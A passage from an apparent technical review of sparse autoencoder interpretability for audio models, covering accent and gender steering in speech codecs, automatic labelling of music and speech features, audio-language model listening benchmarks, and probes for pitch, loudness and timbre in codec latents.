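Coding by strength and coding by position also appear in work on neural audio codecs. In a March 2026 study, Wang and colleagues examined how the latents of four codecs represent accent. EnCodec and DAC are purely acoustic, while Mimi and SpeechTokenizer also carry phonetic information. The researchers averaged each recording's latents over time, trained TopK SAEs on the averages, and trained a classifier on the SAE features to tell American accents from British ones and, in a second task, from those of other regions.

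They tried 16 SAE settings, in which the number of features was 2, 5, 10 or 20 times the number of entries in the latent and the number of active features was 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent of that number. For each setting, they compared the classifier's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two accents) with that of a classifier trained on the averaged latents. They treat a small drop in score as a sign that the codec is interpretable, but it only shows that the features preserve the information in a form the classifier can use.

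DAC had the smallest loss in 13 of the 16 settings on the first task, and SpeechTokenizer had the smallest in 14 of the 16 on the second. Losses mostly shrank as more features became active, and on the second task SpeechTokenizer's features sometimes did slightly better than its latents.

The researchers then tested separately which features were active and how strongly. One classifier received the active features with every strength set to 1. Another received only the strengths, sorted from largest to smallest, with no indication of which features they came from. The table shows the loss in macro-F1 points on the first task, at the setting with the fewest active features, as a range over the four SAE sizes.

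| Codec | Full features | Only which features fire | Only how strongly they fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kilobits a second | 16–20 | 19–45 | 20–26 |
| DAC | 3–9 | 10–12 | 3–5 |
| Mimi and SpeechTokenizer | 5–10 | 7–10 | 19–39 |

Information about accent is mainly in how strongly features fire for DAC, and mainly in which features fire for the two phonetic codecs. The result for EnCodec is less clear, because strength was more informative in three of its four SAE sizes but not in the other. In the smallest SAE, the classifier that saw only which EnCodec features fired scored 41.1, the same as a classifier that always answers "American", because 69.9 per cent of the test recordings are American.

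The codecs also had unequal numbers of active features. Five per cent means 7 active features for EnCodec but 52 for DAC and SpeechTokenizer, because their latents have eight times as many entries. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may affect the comparison.

Comparing EnCodec with itself at different bitrates avoids that problem. In the smallest SAE with 5 per cent of features active, the loss grew from 7.25 points at 1.5 kilobits a second to 17.25 at 6 and 17.78 at 12. The lowest bitrate had the smallest loss in all eight settings the researchers report, but 12 kilobits had a smaller loss than 6 in two of them. The latents gave almost the same score at every bitrate (81.1, 80.2 and 80.2), so the extra loss comes from the SAE step. The researchers suggest that fewer codebooks make accent easier to separate. At 1.5 kilobits, each frame is a sum of only two codebook entries,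 compared with 16 at 12 kilobits.

Averaging over time makes it harder to tell whether a quality is coded by strength or by position. A direction with strength 4 in a quarter of the frames and 0 in the rest has the same average as one with strength 1 in every frame, so apparent coding by strength may reflect how often something happens. Averaging also erases changes in pitch. A melody that spends equal time on all 12 pitch classes averages to the centre of the circle, as would a sound with no pitch.

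The classifier could also be partly recognising microphones or rooms, if British and American speakers are unevenly spread across the 11 datasets the recordings come from. Wang and colleagues made sure that no speaker appeared in both the training and test data, but this would not prevent the problem.

### Steering gender, age and accent

In a September 2026 follow-up, Wang and colleagues dropped the averaging and trained an SAE on individual frames from the same four codecs and from Qwen3-TTS-Tokenizer-12Hz, a newer speech codec. For each pair of groups, such as female and male speakers, they selected the 30 features that fired relatively more often for one group and the 30 that fired relatively more often for the other. They set the source group's features to −α and the target group's to +α wherever these were already active, decoded the result, and had classifiers judge the speech. The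 steering strength α ranged from 0 to 20.

Steering worked best for gender. Steering from female to male brought the classifier's probability of "female" close to zero for every codec. Steering from male to female brought that probability close to 1 for Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen codec, but had a weaker effect for DAC and EnCodec.

Steering age gave less consistent results. Steering older speakers towards youth lowered their predicted age in all five codecs. Steering young speakers towards old age worked best with SpeechTokenizer, where the predicted age reached 52. With the Qwen codec, the predicted age fell and then rose. With DAC it fluctuated, and with EnCodec it never rose above its unsteered level.

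Accent also showed plateaus and reversals. When the researchers steered British speech towards an American accent in EnCodec, DAC and the Qwen codec, most of the change appeared at α = 0, and the effect shrank slightly as α increased. Setting α to 0 deletes the selected features, so removing the source accent did more than strengthening the target. Steering American speech towards a South Asian accent had a modest effect, which partly reversed in Mimi at higher strengths.

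The method may explain some of this. It selects features by how often they fire, which is coding by position, and then sets all their strengths to the same number. If DAC represents accent mainly through strengths, as the first study suggests, this procedure discards much of the relevant information. Large values of α may also push a frame away from what the codec's decoder has learned to handle, like the F sharp that ended up at the centre of the circle.

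Steering generally increased the word error rate and lowered predicted sound quality, so the selected features affect more than the intended trait. Steering randomly chosen features as a control changed the predictions less, particularly for gender, but the researchers ran this control only on Mimi. They selected the features using the same recordings they later steered, so the effects could be smaller on new speech.

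The classifiers are also imperfect. Passing recordings of young speakers through EnCodec, without an SAE, raised their average predicted age from 28 to 37. The South Asian comparison had a weak baseline because the classifier assigned original American recordings only a 57 per cent probability of being American. Passing them through DAC alone raised this to 74 per cent.

Even a large, consistent shift in predicted gender does not show what changed in the voice. Pitch and gender lie along the same main direction in the speech models that Janse van Rensburg and colleagues studied, and the gender classifier is built on wav2vec 2.0, a model of the same kind. Steering could therefore have changed the predictions mainly by raising or lowering the pitch. The steering study did not measure the pitch of the steered speech or test what human listeners heard.

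## Naming features that must be heard

A classifier can detect that steering changed a voice even if nobody knows what the steered features represent. Naming a feature, however, requires examining the moments when it fires. A language model can do this for text by reading, but for sound a person or a model has to listen to a stretch long enough to recognise. The fourth premise behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that researchers can describe features in words with little effort and then check the descriptions. For audio, whether this premise holds depends on the listener as well as the features.

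### Cheap labels for text

Early automatic labelling was expensive because a language model had to predict a feature's strength on every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes two cheaper tests. Detection, which recent studies use, is a yes-or-no test on whole passages. In fuzzing, the model is given a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. Each test costs at most a fifth as much as predicting every token. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that labelling 1.5 million text features with these tests and an open model costs about 1,300 dollars. Earlier methods would have cost about 200,000 dollars.

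The scores are less reliable than the savings. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features. In 91 per cent of the passages that activated a feature, the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (0.5 is chance). Language models given the descriptions reached 0.838. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code.

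Chen found little sign that the language models had used the shortcut. On passages cut at random points, where the shortcut doesn't exist, one scorer's predictions correlated with real activity at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. This suggests that text labels carry information, but a high score on a stored test is weak evidence that they do.

### From 20-millisecond tokens to ten-second clips

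Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, made the first attempt at this on a music generator. They ran about 160,000 clips, most around ten seconds long, through the small and large versions of MusicGen without a text prompt. They took residual-stream activations at five layers of each version and trained four SAEs per layer, 40 in all. The SAEs had 4 or 32 times as many features as the activation has entries, with 32 or 100 features active at a time.

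Because MusicGen's 20-millisecond tokens are too short to recognise by ear, Singh and colleagues averaged each feature's activity over whole clips and represented the feature by the ten clips with the highest averages. A listener can recognise what is in a clip, but can't tell which of its 500 or so tokens activated the feature. If all ten clips contain a harpsichord, Baroque counterpoint and the hiss of an old recording, the feature could be tracking any of the three.

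Before labelling, the researchers dropped every feature that fired in fewer than 1 per cent or more than 25 per cent of the validation clips, counting a clip if the feature was active on at least one token. This left 4,697 of roughly 1.1 million features. About half of those (2,344) came from a single SAE on an early layer of the large model, and only 170 came from the small model.

The filter favours features concentrated in a small share of clips. A harpsichord feature that is active throughout 2 per cent of the clips passes. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand, scattered evenly over all the music, appears in 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup> = 39 per cent of ten-second clips and fails. A loudness feature that is active in nearly every clip also fails. The filter would therefore have removed most features for graded qualities that run through all music, and the remaining features should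 tend to represent genre, instrument and recording style.

Singh and colleagues estimate that labelling one large SAE by hand would take 18.2 hours of listening, assuming that 1 per cent of its 65,536 features are usable and each needs ten ten-second clips. At the same rate, all 4,697 features would take about 130 hours, not counting the time spent choosing labels. Listening takes only about three times as long as reading. Ten passages of 17 tokens, the length in Neuronpedia's stored tests, come to about 130 words, which a person can read in half a minute. Labelling text takes so little human effort because a machine can do the reading, and the researchers needed a machine that could process music in the same way.

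### Gemini and Essentia as listeners

They tried two ways to label the features. The first used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts sound as well as text. It received the ten clips joined together and proposed tags, a name and a description for what they shared. The second used classifiers from Essentia, an open-source music analysis library, to assign tags from fixed lists of genres, moods and instruments.

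To compare Essentia's labels with Gemini's, 80 people each heard three clips for each of ten features, chose the best of the candidate labels and rated their confidence. Their ratings averaged 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia's labels, about "fairly confident" on the scale they saw, and 3.19 for Gemini's, a little above "somewhat confident".

This test is easier to pass than the ones for text. The listeners heard only clips that activated the feature, so the test doesn't penalize labels that are too broad. "Rock" fits any three rock recordings, even if the feature responds to guitar distortion and doesn't activate on most rock. Fixed tags are often broad, which may be part of Essentia's advantage. With 400 features per method and 400 ratings, each feature had only one rater, so the results don't show whether two listeners would have chosen the same label.

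When the researchers listened for themselves, they found some features that matched familiar categories well, such as taiko drums, hardstyle techno, Baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others had no established name. One responds to assorted electronic beeps and glitches, one to a single sustained note on any instrument, one to wavering bell-like sounds, and one to piano with the rigid timing and even loudness of a computer-played pop ballad.

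The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Discovering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, describes some patterns as lacking counterparts in "natural language altogether". The researchers described each published example in a phrase, so those features lack only a standard term. Some of the 4,697 features could still be impossible to describe, but they would be hard to include in a list of examples, and Gemini would have named them anyway.

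### CLAP as a judge

Singh and colleagues also scored every label with CLAP, a model that rates how well a description matches a sound. Essentia's tags scored better than Gemini's here too, though the two sets of scores overlapped considerably. In the large MusicGen model, labels for later layers scored higher on average than labels for earlier ones. The researchers then compared four versions of Gemini, and the oldest, 1.5 Flash, scored best overall, ahead of 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. They call this surprising and acknowledge that CLAP has significant limitations as a metric, but used the result to choose their labeller.

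The newer models may not be worse at labelling music, because there is good evidence that CLAP is a poor measure of how well a label fits a sound. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) asked listeners to rate from 0 to 10 how well 2,405 descriptions matched their sounds. The rank correlation between these ratings and the CLAP score was 0.28 for each of two widely used versions of CLAP, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. About four people rated each pair, and noise in their ratings limits how high any correlation could go. But fine-tuning CLAP on fewer than 2,000 other rated pairs raised the correlation to 0.46, so noise explains only part of the shortfall. *RELATE* (2025) trained a separate predictor on listeners' ratings, and it predicted them better than CLAP did for nearly every kind of sound, with a large gap for music.

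CLAP is also largely insensitive to which instrument a caption gives each property. In *Don't CLAP* (2026), Cheng and Lerch swapped one property between two instruments in the captions of 400 recordings, so that "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" became "a clean guitar and a distorted piano". They tested two versions of CLAP and two similar music models. Averaged over three properties, the models scored the correct caption higher between 43 and 52 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. The swap changed the models' internal vector for the caption less than replacing words with synonyms did, although only the swap changed the meaning.

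A label can therefore get a high CLAP score by naming the right musical elements, however it arranges them. Much of the text in music datasets consists of tags, which could raise the scores of Essentia's tags and of whichever Gemini version writes the most tag-like labels. Human listeners' ratings support the CLAP result for Essentia, but the ranking of the Gemini versions has no such support.

CLAP can also distort a study when it is used both to select features and to score their names. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, trained SAEs on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that also takes sound as input. They kept the 5,000 features whose top clips had the most similar CLAP vectors. One model captioned the clips, and another summarised each feature's captions as a name. A name counted as a match if CLAP rated it similar enough to a reference label from a sound collection. The F1 score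 was 0.60, compared with 0.08 for the raw activations, but some of that gain may come from using CLAP for both selection and scoring.

Their human evaluation is better evidence. Experts listened to the top clips for 50 randomly chosen names and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names based on raw activations. As in the MusicGen study, the experts heard clips that had already activated the feature strongly.

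Faisal and colleagues choose clips by multiplying a feature's average strength over a clip by the share of tokens on which it is active. A feature at strength 1 on every token scores 1 × 1 = 1, while a feature at strength 10 on a tenth of the tokens has the same average strength but scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. This method suits features for rain or an engine, which last for the whole clip, but it will tend to pick the wrong clips for a feature that detects a consonant or a click.

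Other scoring methods avoid some of CLAP's weaknesses. *Text-to-music Generation via Structured Captions AND Interpretable Evaluation* (2026) breaks a description into separate questions and gives each to a network suited to it. This would catch a swapped guitar and piano if the network answering the question can detect the difference.

### Steering MusicGen

Singh and colleagues also tested whether their features affect what MusicGen plays. They gave it the prompt "Simple melody" and added a feature's direction to the residual stream at the highest strength the feature had reached on its top clips. They counted a feature as improved if CLAP's vector for the music was closer to those of the feature's top clips with steering than without it. This happened for 15 to 35 per cent of features, depending on the SAE, and for 268 of 1,071 overall.

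Similarity rose for only 25 per cent of the features, but it would rise for about half if steering changed the music in random directions. This suggests that steering at full strength usually made the music less like the feature's own examples, perhaps because it damaged the sound.

For the features where steering worked, though, people could hear the effect. Ten listeners each judged ten sets, drawn from the 50 features that had responded best. Each set had an example of the target sound and three candidates: the unsteered music, a version steered with the SAE feature, and a version steered by the same amount in a random direction. Listeners matched the SAE-steered clip to the target in 66 of 100 trials and each of the other two in 17. Random steering did no better than none, so the effect depends on the feature's direction, not just on disturbing the model. Because the test used only the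 features that responded best, it doesn't show how many features steer the music audibly.

### Text and speech in one model

None of this work compares sound with text directly, because the models, SAEs and labelling methods all differ from those used on language models. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It studies CosyVoice3, a speech generator built around a small language model. The model takes instructions and a transcript as ordinary text tokens, then produces speech tokens at 25 a second. Both kinds pass through the same residual stream, so one SAE can learn features for both.

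The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 features, 50 of them active per token, on about 250 million tokens. For each feature, they found the 20 tokens that activated it most strongly. They called it an audio feature if at least 80 per cent of those tokens were speech tokens, a text feature if at most 20 per cent were, and a mixed feature otherwise. Gemini 3.0 Pro then wrote a one-sentence label for each feature from its five strongest examples. Its input was the surrounding words with the active token marked for text examples, and a one-second clip centred on the active token for audio examples.

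Gemini then tested the label on examples it had not used to write that label. It rated from 0 to 10 how well each example fitted the label, without knowing which examples came from the feature. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example from the feature gets a higher rating than one from another feature, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers scored 668 features of each kind at layer 20, near the end of the model.

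| | Text features | Audio features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of features at layer 20 | 22% | 74% | 4% |
| AUROC at layer 20 | 0.921 | 0.653 | 0.558 |
| AUROC across the layers tested | 0.90–0.94 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.53–0.69 |

The gap between text and audio appears at every layer tested. Chen's shortcut is unlikely to explain it, because the text examples from other features should have their own active token marked too. But the active token is marked exactly in text, while the audio prompt places the relevant moment only "near the middle" of a clip that spans 25 speech tokens and may contain three or four words. A fairer comparison would show text passages without the mark, or play the active moment separately from its surroundings.

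The text features are also unusually simple. Most respond to a particular word, word fragment or punctuation mark, such as "British" in a description of an accent or the letters "ang" in "anger" and "hanging". Gemini can check such a label by looking for those characters. Part of the gap may therefore come from comparing features for spelling with features for sound. A text feature for irony or politeness might be a fairer match for an audio feature.

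### Steering speech through three features

The researchers also steered three features at layer 20 by raising or lowering each feature's strength on the speech tokens. They used 40 voices and 10 texts, and measured the results with automatic tools.

| Feature's label | Measurement | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter-like vocal events | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | 0.791 |
| Speaker-gender cues | Probability of a male voice | 0.629 | 0.944 one way, 0.063 the other |
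| Speech-rate variation | Length of voiced speech | 3.96 s | 10.57 s one way, 2.75 s the other |

These are large effects from single features, and Koriagin and colleagues report that the spoken content stayed the same when the rate changed. To choose the features, they trained probes for properties such as laughter, picked features that the probes relied on, steered a few samples with each candidate and measured the results. They didn't use the features' labels to choose them. The experiment shows that the SAE contains useful audio features, but a researcher who had only the labels might not have found them.

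Features that steer well are not always good detectors. At layer 20, the feature with the most weight in the laughter probe distinguished laughter from neutral speech with an AUROC of only 0.695, while a probe on the full activation scored 1.000. The laughter and neutral speech came from different datasets, so the probe may have relied partly on differences between the recordings. At layer 16, the feature with the most weight reached 0.929.

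Control over speaking rate doesn't require an SAE either. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) sped up and slowed down 500 recordings without changing the pitch, then subtracted the average activations for slow speech from those for fast speech. They held a speech generator's activations at a chosen point along the resulting direction. With Qwen3-TTS, speech slowed from 3.54 to 2.14 words a second, while the word error rate rose from 6.6 to 8.6 per cent. With CosyVoice2, the predecessor of CosyVoice3, speech slowed from 3.44 to 2.46 words a second, and the error rate rose from 7.3 to 16.2 per cent. A probe could distinguish slow from fast speech at nearly every layer of the three generators they tested, but steering worked only around the middle layers.

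Speaking rate is easy to specify in advance because software can change it in a recording. An SAE is more useful for qualities that nobody thought to specify, and researchers depend on labels for those.

### The feature or the listener

An AUROC of 0.653 could mean that the audio features are muddled or that Gemini can't hear what they represent. A simple model shows why the score alone can't settle this. Suppose the label is true of a share $c$ of the feature's clips and of none of the others, and the scorer notices the property in a share $h$ of the clips that have it. Clips where the scorer notices the property get a high rating, and all others get the same low one. Then

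$$\mathrm{AUROC} = hc + \frac{1-hc}{2} = \frac{1+hc}{2}$$

For audio, 0.653 gives $hc$ = 0.31. The feature could be perfectly consistent while the scorer notices the property 31 per cent of the time, the scorer could be perfect while the label is true of 31 per cent of the clips, or both rates could be 55 per cent. For text, $hc$ is 0.84, and for mixed features it is 0.12.

Gemini both writes the labels and scores them, so its mistakes can also distort the score. If it mistakes heavy breathing for laughter, it will label a breathing feature "laughter" and then confirm the label on new clips of breathing. Consistent mistakes of this kind raise the score, which Koriagin and colleagues list as a limitation. The score falls when Gemini fails to detect a sound. The true quality of the audio labels could therefore be higher or lower than 0.653 suggests.

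Two results suggest that the features, or the SAE that produced them, are partly responsible. One is reconstruction quality, which is measured without a listener. At layer 20, explained variance was 0.08 lower for speech tokens than for text tokens, even though three quarters of the features were audio features. In the early layers, the difference was small and sometimes reversed. The researchers think speech tokens are less predictable and so harder to reconstruct from 50 features.

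The other is the low score for mixed features. Limited access to audio during scoring would weaken only the audio part of the evidence, so mixed features should score somewhere between text and audio features, but they scored below both. The researchers found that many mixed features seemed to combine several meanings, although some had a single clear meaning, such as one for the word "middle" both written and spoken.

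Other results suggest that label quality also depends on the model doing the labelling. When Aparin and colleagues labelled HuBERT and Whisper features with a captioning model trained mainly on music and environmental sound, the model described a detector for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". Gemini 3.0 Pro did much better on some features of the same kind. It identified one CosyVoice3 feature as the consonant "k", and that label perfectly separated the feature's clips from the others. Automatic labelling can evidently identify a speech sound lasting a fraction of a second, though the researchers picked this feature as an example and labels separate clips far less well on average.

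### What audio-language models can hear

Benchmarks from 2026 show large gaps in what audio-language models (language models that accept sound) can hear. In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) changed one property of a short speech recording over time and asked people and models whether it increased or decreased. The nine properties included pitch, volume, speed and background noise. People were right 94.4 per cent of the time. Five models, including Gemini 3 Flash, were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the best averaged 51.8 per cent. Replacing the speech with pure tones helped some models a little, but none passed 70 per cent on any property.

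The information was often present inside the models. Ryu and Yanaka trained linear probes on the four open models, and the probes were almost perfect for volume, noise and roughness, even at the last layer. In Kimi-Audio, retraining only the final step that turns activations into words raised accuracy to 88 per cent on volume and 99 per cent on noise. The same retraining gave only 57 per cent on pitch, because information about pitch fades in the later layers. Retraining layers throughout the model raised accuracy on pitch to 99 per cent.

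Training a labeller specifically to report changes such as a voice getting louder could remove much of the problem. Until someone does, a model that can't detect that change is a poor choice for naming a loudness feature.

There is a similar gap between hearing and naming with melodies. Abbood, Fu and Collier (2026), in *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, played eight famous tunes, including "Happy Birthday" and "Yankee Doodle", to 21 models. Given only a list of titles, none could identify the tunes reliably, and most scored at chance, one in eight. When the researchers also supplied a labelled recording of each tune, seven models passed the researchers' threshold in at least some conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to 100 per cent, so they could match tunes by ear even though they couldn't connect a tune with its title from memory.

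Abbood and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they replaced the titles with neutral codes, because the models favoured some titles regardless of the audio. Cheng and Lerch observed a similar bias in Qwen2-Audio, which chose the correct caption 68 per cent of the time with the music and 64 per cent without it, by picking the more plausible caption. This bias shouldn't raise the CosyVoice3 scores, since each of those comparisons uses one label for all the clips, but it could easily affect how a model writes the label.

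In *RAIL* (2026), 18 of 26 models did better on listening tasks where knowledge of language helps than on tasks such as identifying pitches or following a rhythm. *MRMAD* (2026) tested whether models notice damage to a recording, and all except Gemini 3.1 Pro fell well below human listeners. In *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (2026), some models reported the physical signal where people hear an illusion. A model could therefore label a feature correctly and still use a name that no human listener would recognise.

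These results make it likely that weak listening accounts for a good part of the CosyVoice3 gap, but they don't measure how much. None of the benchmarks uses the labelling task itself, and *VocalGrad* tested a smaller Gemini model than the one Koriagin and colleagues used. Two experiments would test this more directly. First, people could score the same labels on the same clips. If they also reached only about 0.65, better hearing in the model would not close the gap. Second, the scorer could be given a few of a feature's clips, without a label, and judge whether a new clip belongs with them. The melody results suggest that the best models are much better at this kind of matching. A high score would show that the feature is consistent and that the difficulty is in describing it.

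### Names for whole families of features

Researchers can also reduce how much anyone has to listen. In *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, Lin and Xia (2026) use software to shift music up by a semitone. They trained three SAEs together, each on the same recordings at a different one of three neighbouring pitches, and made all three activate the same feature numbers at each moment. If feature 17 in the first SAE responds to C major chords, feature 17 in the second then tends to respond to C sharp major chords, a semitone higher.

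The next step is to search a single SAE for the feature whose direction best matches that shifted version. This gives each feature a successor one semitone up. For some features, following the successors twelve times leads back to the start. Lin and Xia found such rings for the twelve major chords and the twelve minor chords in two models that analyse music. A listener who identifies one feature in a ring as C major can name the other eleven without hearing them.

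They also found a ring of features that nobody had been looking for. In a piece in a major key, one of these features fires when the harmony is built on the fourth note of the scale, but when the key changes, a different feature fires for that harmony. Heard alone, such a feature would be hard to tell from an ordinary chord detector, but its place in the ring and its behaviour across keys show what it tracks.

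Training encourages the three SAEs to line up but can't guarantee it, and Lin and Xia show examples where the method fails. The method also works only for qualities that software can change in a recording in regular steps, such as pitch in semitones, or speed. Qualities like "romantic" or "Baroque" have no such steps.

Names and features may not correspond one to one. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) compared roughly 300 tags, such as genres, moods and instruments, with the features of SAEs trained on ten-second music clips. A typical tag matched a small group of features, so a label for any one of them would be incomplete. Some uses don't require labels. *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026) feeds the MusicGen features of Singh and colleagues into a network that predicts how listeners will rate a piece, and that network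 can use features that nobody has named.

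## Measuring pitch, loudness and timbre in audio latents

Software can measure some qualities of sound without a listener. In October 2025, Paek and colleagues used such measurements to interpret the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without describing them in words. They measured the pitch, loudness and brightness of the sound in each frame and trained linear probes to predict these measurements from the features. The probes' weights indicate which features are associated with, for example, the note C4. Even a frame too short to recognise by ear can have a measurable pitch, so the method avoids one of the main obstacles to automatic labelling.

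### From latents to measured properties

The researchers trained SAEs on latents from three sources. The first is the VAE of DiffRhythm, a flow-matching model that generates whole songs. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the encoder from Stable Audio 2 and retrained only the decoder, so DiffRhythm shares a latent space with the Stable Audio models. That space has 64 numbers per frame and 21.5 frames a second. The second source is EnCodec, with 128 numbers per frame. The third is WavTokenizer, a codec that Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed to store each frame as a single code. Its latents have 512 numbers per frame.

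The SAE has one unusual step. After the encoder computes the strengths of the $m$ features, it rescales them:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad f = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

This RMS normalisation divides the strengths by their root mean square, so their overall size is the same in every frame. Paek and colleagues added it because they found it prevents artifacts when someone edits the features.

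They measured pitch with CREPE, a neural pitch tracker, and loudness as the root mean square of the waveform in a short window. For timbre they used the spectral centroid, which is the average frequency in the sound, weighted by strength:

$$C = \frac{\sum_k \nu_k\,|X_k|}{\sum_k |X_k|}$$

Here $|X_k|$ is the strength of frequency $\nu_k$. Sounds with a high centroid, such as a cymbal's, tend to seem bright. The researchers call the centroid a simplified proxy for timbre, since two instruments can be equally bright and still sound different.

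They divided pitch into 66 bins, each a semitone wide, and divided loudness and the centroid into 20 bins of equal width. For each property $a$, a linear probe then predicts the bin from the features:

$$p^{(a)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W^{(a)} f + b^{(a)})$$

Feature $j$ contributes $W^{(a)}_{kj} f_j$ to the score of bin $k$. To push a sound towards bin $k$, the researchers add row $k$ of $W^{(a)}$, which they call the control vector $w_k$, to the features at a strength $\alpha$, then normalise again and decode the result.

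The data came to about 31 hours of audio, made up of 11.7 hours of pop and rock singing, 11.2 hours of four-part chorales, 7.8 hours of drums, and about half an hour each of piano and guitar.

### How sparse the features are

Paek and colleagues report each SAE's sparsity ratio, the share of its features that are inactive. They trained SAEs of five sizes, from 2,048 to 16,384 features, with five values of the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The table converts the range of ratios for each kind of latent into active features per frame, for the smallest and largest sizes. The actual range at either size may be narrower.

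| Latents | Numbers per frame | Sparsity ratio | Active features of 2,048 | Active features of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRhythm | 64 | 0.65–0.98 | 41–717 | 328–5,734 |
| EnCodec | 128 | 0.55–0.95 | 102–922 | 819–7,373 |
| WavTokenizer | 512 | 0.993–0.999 | 2–14 | 16–115 |

Rebuilding a DiffRhythm latent exactly never takes more than 64 directions. At a sparsity ratio of 0.98, where 2% of features are active, only the smallest SAE could use fewer than that, because the next size up has 4,096 features, about 82 of them active. The sparsest EnCodec SAE, used in the main editing example, has 16,384 features. At its ratio of 0.95, about 819 are active in each frame, which is more than six times the number of dimensions in the latent.

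The loss function may be part of the reason. As published, the L1 penalty applies to $h$, the strengths before normalisation. Making all the encoder's weights and biases 100 times smaller makes $h$ and the penalty 100 times smaller too, but doesn't change the normalised strengths $f$ or the reconstruction. Training can therefore reduce the penalty without switching any features off. Cunningham and colleagues prevented a similar problem by fixing the lengths of the decoder directions. Applying the penalty to $f$ would prevent this one. With 16,384 features, the sum of the normalised strengths ranges from 128 if one feature is active to 16,384 if all are equally active, regardless of the encoder's scale.

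One result may be a sign of this problem. A higher penalty should normally give a sparser SAE, but the sparsest EnCodec SAE had a penalty of 0.1, even though the researchers also tried 0.15.

WavTokenizer's features are much sparser. Its small codebook could explain this more simply than Paek and colleagues' suggestion that its codes already represent "highly disentangled features". WavTokenizer has one codebook with 4,096 entries, so a quantized frame can only be one of 4,096 vectors. An SAE with at least that many features could assign one feature to each entry and reconstruct every frame perfectly with one active feature. This would be a lookup table, and its sparsity ratio would be above 0.999 even if every code mixed pitch, loudness and timbre. EnCodec's latents are discrete too, but eight codes per frame allow up to 2<sup>80</sup> combinations, far too many for a lookup table.

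### What the probe scores show

Pitch was the easiest property to predict. The probes chose the right bin 75 to 87 per cent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with sparsity. For loudness, accuracy was 56 to 63 per cent with EnCodec and 17 to 49 per cent with the other two. For timbre, it was 17 to 46 per cent across all three. Random guessing would give 1.5 per cent for pitch and 5 per cent for loudness and timbre. The researchers conclude that SAE features "naturally align with acoustic properties".

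That conclusion requires a comparison with probes trained on the latents themselves, which they didn't train. Pitch could be just as easy to read from the 64 numbers in a DiffRhythm latent, without the SAE. If sparsity made pitch readable, probe accuracy should also have changed more as the SAEs became sparser.

Even a higher score for the SAE features wouldn't prove that the SAE had found meaningful directions. A pitch probe has 66 × 64 = 4,224 weights on a DiffRhythm latent but about 1.08 million on 16,384 SAE features. The encoder's ReLU also lets a linear probe detect patterns that are not linear in the latent. Suppose a frame is loud whenever one number in its latent, $x$, is far from zero in either direction. No linear probe on $x$ can separate loud frames from quiet ones, but a linear probe on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ can, because their sum is $|x|$. An encoder with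 random weights would also provide many such features. A fair test therefore also needs an SAE with a random, frozen encoder, the control that Korznikov and colleagues ran on text.

Other studies have compared SAE features with the original vectors. In Wang and colleagues' work on accent, features from sparse SAEs usually gave worse predictions than the codec latents, especially for EnCodec. In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable*, SAEs concentrated voice qualities such as pitch in fewer features but didn't make them easier to predict. If the same is true of latents, the benefit of an SAE is that it concentrates information in fewer features. Paek and colleagues didn't measure this because their probes could use every feature at once.

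The pitch labels are also questionable for the chorales and drums, which make up 60 per cent of the audio. CREPE outputs one pitch at a time, but a four-part chorale usually has several at once, and many drum sounds have no definite pitch. If CREPE outputs similar pitches for similar drum hits, a probe can score well by recognising the drum.

A baseline that always gives the most common answer would show how much of the accuracy comes from uneven bins. *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes* (2026), which studies the melodies at the ends of English phrases, reports such a baseline. Its nonlinear probes did better than its linear ones, particularly when distinguishing five melodies.

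*Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (2026) examines RAVE, one of the models that Paek and colleagues planned to study next. It measures how strongly the decoder's activations, not the model's latents, encode pitch, tempo and other properties. On synthetic sounds, the correlation was 0.45 for pitch, about five times the null baseline, and 0.76 for tempo, about nine times the baseline. On natural audio, nonlinear probes explained 56 per cent of the variance on average, 15 percentage points more than linear probes, so the activations encode some of this information nonlinearly.

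### Whether normalisation discards loudness

RMS normalisation gives the features the same overall strength in every frame, so it might erase loudness, depending on how the latent represents volume. If turning up the volume only scaled up the latent vector, and the encoder had no biases, quiet and loud versions of a sound would have identical normalised features.

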